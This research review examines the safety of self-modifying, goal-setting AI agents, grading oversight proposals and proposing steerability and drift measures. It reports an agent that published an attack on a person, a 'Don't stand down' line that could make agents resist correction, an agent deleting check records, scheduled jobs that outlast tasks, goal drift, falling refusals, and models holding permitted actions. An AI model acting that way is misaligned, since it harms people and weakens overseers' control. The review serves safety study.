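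Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the agent's SOUL.md file. The file included the line "Don't stand down", a request to tell the user about any changes to the file, and a closing invitation for the agent to update it as it learned who it was. The operator didn't know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent edited or added other parts, but he can't prove it. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

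Even if the agent did write that line, the file invited such edits, so the edit wouldn't show that the agent was resisting its operator. But an edit like this could make an agent resist later, because an agent that reads "Don't stand down" at the start of every session may argue with the next person who corrects it, even though it never set out to protect a goal.

Locking an agent's settings may not be enough to prevent this. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes a built-in tool that can read the configuration but not change it. That restriction doesn't protect a text file such as SOUL.md if the agent can edit it by other means. Another tool creates scheduled jobs that keep running after the original task ends, so someone who forbids a goal also needs to check for jobs the agent scheduled while pursuing it.

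## What the safety proposals recommend and what has been tried

Locking an agent's files and checking for leftover jobs are ordinary security measures. Researchers who study the safety of open-ended AI want more, but they have tested little of what they propose. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments. Hughes and colleagues want safety built into every exchange of knowledge between people and AI. Sheth and colleagues make the most proposals, which they offer as research directions rather than solutions.

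In the table, a proposal counts as tested if someone has tried it on an agent that sets its own goals or modifies itself, and measured whether the agent became safer. None of the proposals meets this standard. A proposal counts as partly tested if researchers have tried only a simpler version or measured something else.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by a model of human preferences | Ecoffet and colleagues | Partly tested |
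| Selective discovery | Ecoffet and colleagues | Untested |
| Automatic interpretability for new architectures | Ecoffet and colleagues | Untested |
| Two simulators of differing accuracy | Ecoffet and colleagues | Untested |
| Human understanding as a minimum specification | Hughes and colleagues | Partly tested |
| Rapid adaptation by institutions | Hughes and colleagues | Untested |
| Layered oversight | Sheth and colleagues | Partly tested |
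| Co-evolving oversight | Sheth and colleagues | Untested |
| Exploration near known-safe behaviour | Sheth and colleagues | Partly tested |
| Complexity or novelty budgets | Sheth and colleagues | Partly tested |
| Constitutional rules | Sheth and colleagues | Partly tested |
| Continually updated alignment | Sheth and colleagues | Partly tested |
| Repeated evaluation | Sheth and colleagues | Partly tested |

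### Overseers that scale

People can't look at everything a self-directed agent produces. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model on human preferences and letting it do most of the selecting. People might compare 500 pairs of goals, for example, and the model would then rank thousands more. Torne and colleagues similarly used people's comparisons to guide a robot's exploration, but they measured learning, not safety.

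A preference model is least reliable on goals unlike any that people have rated, and an open-ended agent keeps producing such goals. If the model scores them low, the agent explores less, but if it scores them high, dangerous goals get through. Having people review the unfamiliar goals helps, but it brings back some of the work the model was meant to save them.

Sheth and colleagues propose layered oversight, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable model or a person. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 goals, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of those along with 5% of the harmless ones. At 20 seconds each, a person could review the 585 flagged goals in about three hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take about 56 hours. The agent loses little exploration, because the person can restore harmless goals. But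 the monitor misses the other ten harmful goals, so the person never sees them. Shen and colleagues' supervising model also makes a quick check before reasoning at length, though they tested whether it improved answers, not whether it prevented harm.

A fixed monitor may become outdated as the agent learns, so Sheth and colleagues also suggest overseers that learn alongside the agent and might be open-ended themselves. For example, if a kitchen robot learned to use the oven, its overseer would start creating tests for fire hazards.

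An overseer like this becomes as hard to predict as the agent, so somebody has to watch the overseer. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several ways that systems can fail when they adapt to each other. The agent may learn to exploit its evaluator, or the two may adapt so closely that they do badly with any other partner. The survey develops no concrete safeguards against these failures. A more capable agent could make the problem worse. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) argues that when an evaluation is flawed, better search can raise the score faster without producing the behaviour people wanted.

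A partial remedy is to keep part of the system fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al.) suggests exploring an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Designers could also let an overseer that learns add restrictions but not lift them. Its mistakes would then limit exploration, at least until people removed the unnecessary bans, but would not make the system less safe.

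### Making people understand what the agent has found

Hughes and colleagues want safety methods wherever AI systems build on each other's discoveries, people learn from AI, AI learns from people, or people learn from one another. They regard a system that people can't understand as failing to meet a minimum specification.

For a self-directed agent, this could mean teaching each new skill to a person before using it outside a simulation. The person would then predict what the agent would do in cases they hadn't seen. The agent could explore no faster than people learn, and it would have to give up skills nobody could follow. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that people can improve at Go by learning from AlphaGo, which is some evidence that such teaching can work. But nobody has shown that this kind of learning lets people catch dangerous behaviour.

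People may also accept a convincing but wrong explanation. Sheth and colleagues point to evidence that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them. That is a good reason to test people's predictions instead of asking whether they feel they understand.

Interpretability research examines an agent's internal workings to try to avoid relying on the agent's own account. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the usual methods often need manual analysis and suit particular kinds of neural network. If a search invented a new kind, researchers might be unable to reverse-engineer it, just as neuroscientists still haven't reverse-engineered the brain. Ecoffet and colleagues would like methods that work out new architectures automatically, and suggest first applying existing techniques to agents from current open-ended searches. Agents could keep exploring in simulation during this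 analysis, but waiting for it to finish before deploying them might take a long time.

The problem is easier for now because many self-improving agents leave their language model frozen and change only code or notes, which people can read.

People may understand an agent and still be unable to direct it. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system while keeping it open-ended. Without direction, it might keep producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. Hughes and colleagues want the system to alert people to unexpected and possibly important findings, which matters because people can't ask about a discovery they don't know exists.

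Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers would give a controller an exact objective, train it to choose the incentives for an open-ended search, and test whether the resulting agents met the objective. This would separate the difficulty of steering the search from the difficulty of specifying what people want.

### Finding good things without trying bad ones

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a main test of selective discovery in which a program has to find good solutions only in the wanted categories. The program would use MAP-Elites, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains. This algorithm keeps a grid in which each cell, or niche, represents a different kind of solution and stores the best one found so far. It repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly, tests the result, and updates the grid.

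In the proposed test, designers would control which cells the algorithm can take solutions from to modify. For instance, if some cells held ways of walking that nearly toppled a robot, the algorithm could stop building on them. It would then miss any useful gait that it could reach only through those cells.

However, the algorithm usually tries a gait before finding out that it topples the robot. If one trial in 1,000 ends in disaster, a run of 10,000 trials will almost certainly include one. For a 95% chance of no disasters in that run, the risk per trial would need to be about one in 195,000. The algorithm therefore needs a way to predict disasters, such as knowledge of how the niches relate to each other or a simulator in which disasters do no damage.

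Simulators omit parts of reality, so Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training the agent in one simulator and using a more accurate one to stand in for reality. With POET, researchers could change some of the physical constants of the obstacle courses or rebuild them in a more realistic physics engine. The same idea could apply to software agents. For example, testing Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent on a large mock inbox might have revealed the problem before the agent reached her real inbox.

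This loses little useful exploration, because skills that fail in the second simulator would often fail in reality too. But both simulators can omit the same thing, and Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the differences between the two won't fully represent those between simulation and the real world.

### Staying close to what is safe

Sheth and colleagues suggest letting an agent explore only within some distance of behaviour that people already know to be safe. Suppose people have measured the harm $h(x)$ from a behaviour $x$, and they know that harm rises by at most $L$ for each unit of distance $d$. Then for a new behaviour $x'$,

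$$h(x') \le h(x) + L\,d(x,x')$$

If the limit on harm is 0.02, the known behaviour scores 0.005 and $L$ is 0.1, the agent can safely move a distance of 0.15. This kind of bound makes sense for something like a robot arm, where moving slightly faster usually does only slightly more damage. Reinforcement learning researchers have developed related methods for safe exploration.

Measuring the distance between goals makes much less sense when the goals are in language. "Store the juice in the jug" and "store the bleach in the jug" differ by one word, but the second might poison someone who drinks from the jug. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge novelty and risk where designers can't define them formally. But if a model could reliably judge a goal's risk, the distance would add little.

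Designers also have to decide whether each newly accepted behaviour becomes a starting point for the next. If it does, 50 steps of 0.15 can take the agent 7.5 away from anything people originally checked. Otherwise, the agent can never go more than 0.15 from those checked behaviours, which defeats most of the purpose of open-ended exploration. A compromise is to extend the safe region only after people have tested the new behaviour, though this means waiting for the tests.

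### Budgets for change

A complexity or novelty budget limits how much an agent can change at a time, so that its overseers can keep up. A household robot might be allowed only five new skills a week because its owner can't check more. This slows the agent and may rule out large jumps. The strongest objection is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger, since deleting one line of code can remove a safety check.

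Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, come closest to a theory of such budgets. They would accept a change only if it improves performance by a set margin on data set aside for testing and keeps the agent under a complexity cap that depends on how much data it has. Suppose a program uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two groups. With 20 points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that the program will sort new ones correctly. The cap prevents an agent from reaching this state through a series of changes that each seem helpful. The guarantee covers only the agent's ability to learn from data, so the agent could still learn something harmful.

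Other researchers limit mistakes instead of complexity. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, spread a fixed allowance for error over an agent's whole series of self-modifications. If $\delta_t$ is the chance of wrongly accepting a change at test $t$, then

$$P(\text{any wrong acceptance}) \le \sum_t \delta_t \le \delta$$

One way to divide the allowance is $\delta_t = \delta/(t(t+1))$. With a total of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.8% and the tenth less than 0.05%. Later changes therefore need much stronger evidence, and the agent will miss more real improvements. An acceptance counts as wrong only if the change fails to improve a specified score, so a harmful change that raised the score would still pass.

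Requiring every change to be an improvement can also block changes that lower performance at first but lead to better agents later. The best agent that the *Darwin Gödel Machine* found on one set of programming tasks had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. This requirement would have rejected both, although the search might have found another route.

### Rules and updates

Constitutional rules are general principles that an agent should follow in any situation, such as "never disable a smoke alarm". A few clear rules limit exploration only slightly, but Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cover every danger. An agent that rewrites itself may also drop its rules. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety can deteriorate as agents modify their models, memories, tools and workflows, even when they use leading language models. Preliminary prompt-based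 countermeasures helped somewhat but fell far short of solving the problem.

Continually updated alignment would retrain the agent as its abilities and surroundings change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) suggests this might be necessary because training agents on data they produce themselves can make them carry out harmful instructions they used to refuse. Existing methods for updating alignment mostly suit bounded tasks, according to Sheth and colleagues, and frequent retraining might make an agent avoid anything unfamiliar. If the agent had already changed what people want, retraining would only align it with preferences it had helped to create.

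There is more direct evidence for repeated evaluation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares how often models respond unsafely with and without a memory of their past successes. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't follow an agent through many rounds of change. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence about whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again.

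The safety proposals also warn that harmless information can become dangerous when an agent reuses it. For example, an owner might ask a robot to leave the back door unlocked for one delivery, and the robot might save this as a rule for every afternoon. Deleting the rule wouldn't help if the robot had already copied it into another skill. Confirming a repair is therefore harder than showing a weakness with one successful attack, because it requires checking everywhere the information could influence the agent again.

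Testing takes time, and an agent can do harm between tests. Sheth and colleagues want benchmarks that change as the agent becomes more capable, but a changing test makes it hard to tell whether the agent is getting safer. Developers could keep some tests fixed for comparison and add new ones for new abilities.

Hughes and colleagues want society to update too, with institutions that prepare for discoveries in advance and change the rules quickly afterwards. Acting too early means regulating something people don't yet understand, while waiting can let a harmful technology become entrenched. They hope for safety that gets stronger with each failure, which is sensible for mistakes people can recover from but doesn't help with irreversible ones. Delaying the release of new skills would give institutions more time, but it would also slow the agents that build on those skills.

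### What developers do in practice

Developers' accounts describe simpler precautions. The table compares the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, with SEA, a self-improving agent from JPMorgan Chase. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA.

| | *Darwin Gödel Machine* | SEA |
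|---|---|---|
| What the agent can change | Its own Python code | Its prompts, tools and memory, and its choice among short strategy instructions |
| What stays fixed | The language model and the rules for choosing which agents to modify | The language model |
| Test before keeping a change | The new agent must run and still be able to edit code | A statistical gate with a fixed allowance for error |
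| Record | An archive of agents and their code changes | A log of every decision and the error allowance it used |

SEA comes closest to a working error budget, but its main results don't test the gate on changes to its own software. Sengupta left that gate out of the live runs because it took too long, which shows how easily a slow check gets dropped. The other mechanisms helped the agent solve four more of 52 programming tasks with one language model and five more with another, in single runs. These gains provide little evidence about safety.

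Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, monitored the code changes, and didn't deploy the agents in real development work. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, although one agent removed the records that a check relied on. The sandbox would have limited the damage from more harmful behaviour, but they did no comparison run without these precautions to show how much they mattered.

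Both systems are research prototypes, so they are weak evidence about how the largest AI companies supervise their agents. They were also slow enough for people to follow. A run of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, roughly six a day, so one person could have looked at every change. Supervising a system that produced 6,000 a day would require some of the untested proposals.

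## Measuring steerability and drift in the goals an agent pursues

Testing those proposals would require a way to tell whether people are steering an agent. Steerability is how far, how fast and for how long human input changes which goals an agent pursues. Measuring it means comparing the agent's goals after the input with its goals before, and with the goals it would have pursued without it. A log of a robot practising what its owner asked for isn't enough evidence of steering, because the robot might have practised it anyway.

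### Spread and drift

The simplest measures start from $p_i$, the share of its episodes that an agent spends on each kind of goal $i$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

An agent that divides its time equally among six kinds of goal has an entropy of $\ln 6$, or about 1.79. People came close to this equal split with the potions in Molinaro and colleagues' experiment.

The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of goals (six in this example). It is one of the Hill numbers $D^q$ that Colas and colleagues used for LMA3. If an agent spends half its time on one kind of goal and a tenth on each of five others, $D^0$ is still 6, but $D^1$, the exponential of the entropy, is about 4.5 and $D^2$ is about 3.3. Higher values of $q$ give more weight to common goals. $D^2$ is therefore useful for detecting that an agent has become preoccupied with one kind of goal,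 but it barely changes when the agent occasionally pursues a dangerous one.

These numbers also ignore which goals the agent pursues. Imagine a robot that spends 50% of its practice on desserts, 30% on cleaning and 20% on fetching things. A few months later, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The entropy is 1.03 in both periods, although the robot's priorities have reversed. This change is goal-distribution drift, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the earlier shares $P$ and the later shares $Q$ detects it:

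$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.27$$

The result is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Identical shares would give 0.

This divergence works badly for agents that keep inventing goals. It is infinite if the agent has dropped one kind of goal, and a new kind that appears only in the later period adds nothing to the sum. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each period with the average of the two. It can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and for the robot it is about 0.07.

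Some of the measured drift will be due to chance. With three kinds of goal and 100 episodes in each period, an agent whose habits hadn't changed would still show a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.02 nats on average. This amount grows with the number of kinds, so measuring drift in an agent with hundreds of kinds of goal takes far more episodes.

Measured drift also depends on which periods people compare. Shen and colleagues note that agents drift gradually, through actions that each seem plausible. If the robot's priorities reversed in ten equal steps, each step would measure only about 0.003 nats, too little to notice. The ten steps would add up to about 0.03 nats, far less than the 0.27 between start and finish. People should therefore compare each new period with a fixed early one as well as with the period just before it.

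A high drift score isn't necessarily bad. An agent that seeks learning progress is supposed to move on from goals it has mastered, and an open-ended agent whose goals never drifted would have stopped exploring.

### Five measures of steering

To measure steerability, somebody has to ask the agent for something and then see what changes. These results are invented:

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
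|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Share of added goals that the agent attempts at least 20 times | 15 of 20 goals, or 75% |
| Delay | Median number of episodes between a request and the first attempt | 40 episodes |
| Persistence | Episodes after input stops until half of its effect has gone | 300 episodes |
| Recurrence | Share of attempts, after a ban, that pursue the forbidden kind of goal | 0.5% |
| Loss on other goals | Fall in the success rate on a fixed set of unrelated goals | 4 percentage points |

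To measure persistence, suppose a robot normally spends 2% of its episodes loading the dishwasher, and its owner's requests raise this to 12%. If the share has fallen to 7% after 300 episodes without a request, half of the effect is gone. The advice to Nachkov and colleagues' agent would have scored very low on this measure, because the agent soon lost it.

Delay can be misleading if researchers leave out the requested goals that the agent never attempted, because an agent that immediately took up one request in 20 and ignored the rest would seem very responsive. Researchers should measure recurrence by what the agent attempts, because the share of forbidden goals that pass a filter (about 0.52% in the earlier example) doesn't include forbidden things the agent does under the name of a permitted goal.

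The last measure is included because an agent that only loaded the dishwasher would score perfectly on the first three. The 69 test goals that Colas and colleagues wrote for LMA3 would suit this measure. They also tested each agent on 200 goals that only other agents had discovered, which could reveal losses that human-written goals would not.

### Why counting labels misleads

All these measures depend on sorting goals into kinds, and the obvious way to do that is by their labels. This can go wrong in both directions:

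| Labels | Behaviour | Result from labels | Result from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six synonyms for "pick up the apple", used equally often | Always picks up the apple | Six effective goals | One effective goal |
| "Slice the apple" becomes "cut the apple" | Stays the same | Complete drift | No drift |
| "Tidy the kitchen" throughout | Puts knives in the drawer at first, later throws them away | No drift | Complete drift |

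The bottom row is the dangerous one, since a supervisor reading the labels would see a perfectly stable agent.

Colas and colleagues grouped goals by their first word, which is only a partial remedy. They acknowledge that different first words can name similar behaviour and that the same first word can cover different behaviours. They also used a language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Such a model would probably put "grab the apple" beside "pick up the apple", but it processes only the sentences, so it couldn't detect that the knives were in the bin.

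Researchers therefore need to cluster the behaviour separately, with the labels hidden. In a text kitchen, they could record which objects had moved or changed by the end of each episode, and group the episodes with the same changes. They should settle the grouping rules before comparing periods, because choosing broader or narrower groups can easily make drift appear or disappear. They also need a group for episodes that fit nowhere else. If that group keeps growing, the agent is doing things the researchers didn't anticipate when they wrote the rules.

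End states are also an incomplete record of what an agent did. An agent that searches a drawer and then closes it leaves the kitchen as it was, so the sequence of actions matters too.

### Forking a run

Even a good measure of how an agent's goals changed doesn't show why they changed. If a robot starts loading the dishwasher after its owner asks, the request may have caused the change, or the robot may have been about to start anyway.

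Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help separate the two, though they designed it to study how predictable open-ended search is. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy its complete state, and continue the copies independently with different random seeds. The idea comes from experiments on evolution in living organisms and software. Because the copies share a history, differences between them come from chance events after the split. If the copies end up pursuing much the same goals, the earlier history largely determined the outcome. If their goals differ widely, forecasts of what the agent will do next are not very reliable.

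LMA3's results contain a rough version of this. Colas and colleagues trained each version of the agent five times and counted the goals that only one run had discovered. But those runs all started from scratch, and the same goal reworded with a synonym would have counted as a new one.

The experiment becomes a test of steering if people intervene in some of the branches. Suppose researchers make 20 copies of the robot and ask ten of them to load the dishwasher. The ten that weren't asked spend an average of 3% of their episodes on it, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, while the ten that were asked spend 12%, with a standard deviation of 3. The difference is 9 points and its standard error is about 1.1, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. If both standard deviations were 10 points, the standard error would be about 4.5, and the same difference would be much less convincing.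 With only one branch of each kind, researchers couldn't tell these cases apart because they couldn't measure how much branches of the same kind vary.

A third group should receive a message of similar length that doesn't ask for anything. Any new text in an agent's prompt might change what it does next, and without this group researchers would mistake that change for obedience.

Forking an agent at several points in its development would show whether it becomes harder to steer. A request at episode 1,000 might change everything the agent does afterward, but it might have less effect at episode 9,000, when the agent already has thousands of established goals.

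The copy has to include everything that affects later choices, such as the policy's weights, the agent's notes, its list of goals and the state of its world. Making such a copy is easy in a simulation but impossible for an agent that works on the live internet or with real customers.

### What researchers have measured so far

Researchers mostly study goal drift by giving an agent one goal and then tempting it to abandon that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt to instruct each model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Every stock served one aim at the expense of the other, so the researchers could judge the agent's goal from what it bought. They then showed the agent news articles and stakeholder emails that supported the opposite aim but did not order the agent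 to adopt it.

Their main score compares $\phi_e$, the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, with $\phi_b$, the share in a run without such pressure:

$$GD = \max(\phi_b - \phi_e,\ 0)$$

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. Each test used 20 random seeds. With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and to ignore the other aim significantly reduced drift in every case.

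In a harder test, the agent's instructions were to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at buying the right new ones. An overseer who watches only which goals an agent starts pursuing could therefore miss its failure to stop pursuing the old ones.

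Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense made drift worse as the nonsense accumulated, while filler text of the same length had much less effect. Arike and colleagues took this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns in their own history. If so, agents that set their own goals may be especially prone to drift, because their prompts often include a record of their past goals.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The models recovered much better in a similar test with a hospital emergency room scenario, so the problem depends a lot on the setting.

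Some of these models identified the right goal but still failed to follow it. Asking them what their goal was would not have revealed this failure, even though the older models' stated goals had generally matched their behaviour in Arike and colleagues' tests.

One experiment by Menon and colleagues comes close to measuring uptake. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions and checked whether it switched over the next ten steps. GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, although Claude usually switched when it could reason at length first. The experiment doesn't measure persistence, because the new instruction stayed in the prompt throughout.

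Researchers have also measured how safety changes when agents modify themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports large falls in how often agents refused harmful coding requests:

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: the agent added strategies from three rounds of programming tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow: software spent 20 rounds improving how the agent organised its work | 36.3% | 5.6% |

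The memory experiment compared an agent with no notes to one with notes in its prompt, so part of the fall in refusals could come from having any long programming text in the prompt. Irrelevant notes would have been a good control. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%.

To study changes to the model itself, the researchers trained two models with the *Absolute Zero* method for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually. To study tools, they gave agents an ordinary task followed by a similar but riskier one. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This result shows a risk but does not establish drift, because there is no earlier measurement to compare it with.

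In another test, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers plausibly blame that episode, but they used only ten test questions at each check. They could have tested their explanation directly by copying the agent at round 50 and withholding the rating from half of the copies.

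The test of *Absolute Zero* models, which set their own tasks, is the closest to a test of self-chosen goals. But it measured how the models responded to harmful requests, not how the tasks they invented changed.

In *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026), models read 106 descriptions of an agent about to act, for example by issuing a debt notice, together with the available evidence, and decided whether to go ahead or hold the action for review. This is a narrower test than the benchmark's name suggests. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held.

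The imbalance is clear, but its size depends on who decides the right answers. When the majority view of three human raters decided them, the figures were 41.1% and 0.36%. Serdar and Mertayak acknowledge that permitted actions may also have been harder to judge than forbidden ones.

Scoring both kinds of error also makes sense for goal filters. If a filter had the benchmark's main error rates and received 500 forbidden goals and 9,500 permitted ones, it would let through only about five forbidden goals but reject about 2,700 permitted ones. This filter would score very well on a measure of recurrence alone. The benchmark can't measure persistence, though, because each scenario is a single decision and nothing happens after a refusal.

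None of these studies follows an agent that sets its own goals over a long run and measures how human input changes those goals.

### The missing experiment

LMA3's text kitchen would be a good place to start, with a newer language model. Researchers could let the agent explore for 5,000 episodes, copy its state 40 times, and run each copy for another 5,000:

| Ten branches each | Human input during the first 2,000 episodes | What it would show |
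|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | How far the goals diverge by chance |
| Placebo | Messages that ask for nothing | The effect of being interrupted |
| Added goals | Requests to practise using the dishwasher | Uptake, delay and loss on other goals |
| Veto | A ban on cooking, which the agent already does often | Recurrence and loss on other goals |

After those 2,000 episodes, the researchers would stop sending messages and watch the agent for the remaining 3,000. They would leave the earlier requests wherever the agent had stored them, so the experiment would measure what the agent kept. The ban would remain in force, and they would check whether the agent returned to cooking under other names.

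The researchers would cluster behaviour without seeing the labels or knowing which group a branch belonged to. People would also check a sample of the reported successes, since the agent's own judge makes mistakes. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as successful steering, such as the added goals still getting at least half of their extra practice after 1,000 episodes of silence.

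The experiment would be inexpensive. Colas and colleagues estimated that a run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240 in 2023. At that rate, the shared first half and all 40 branches would cost about $4,900, though a newer model could cost more or less. Since every branch would inherit the same history, researchers should repeat the experiment from at least two other starting runs. Two repeats would bring the total to about $15,000.

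LMA3 is too simple to resist the requests, so a second version of the experiment should use an agent that plans, keeps notes and can edit its own files, in a simulated world that researchers can copy. The researchers could then also record whether the agent rewrote or deleted the requests.
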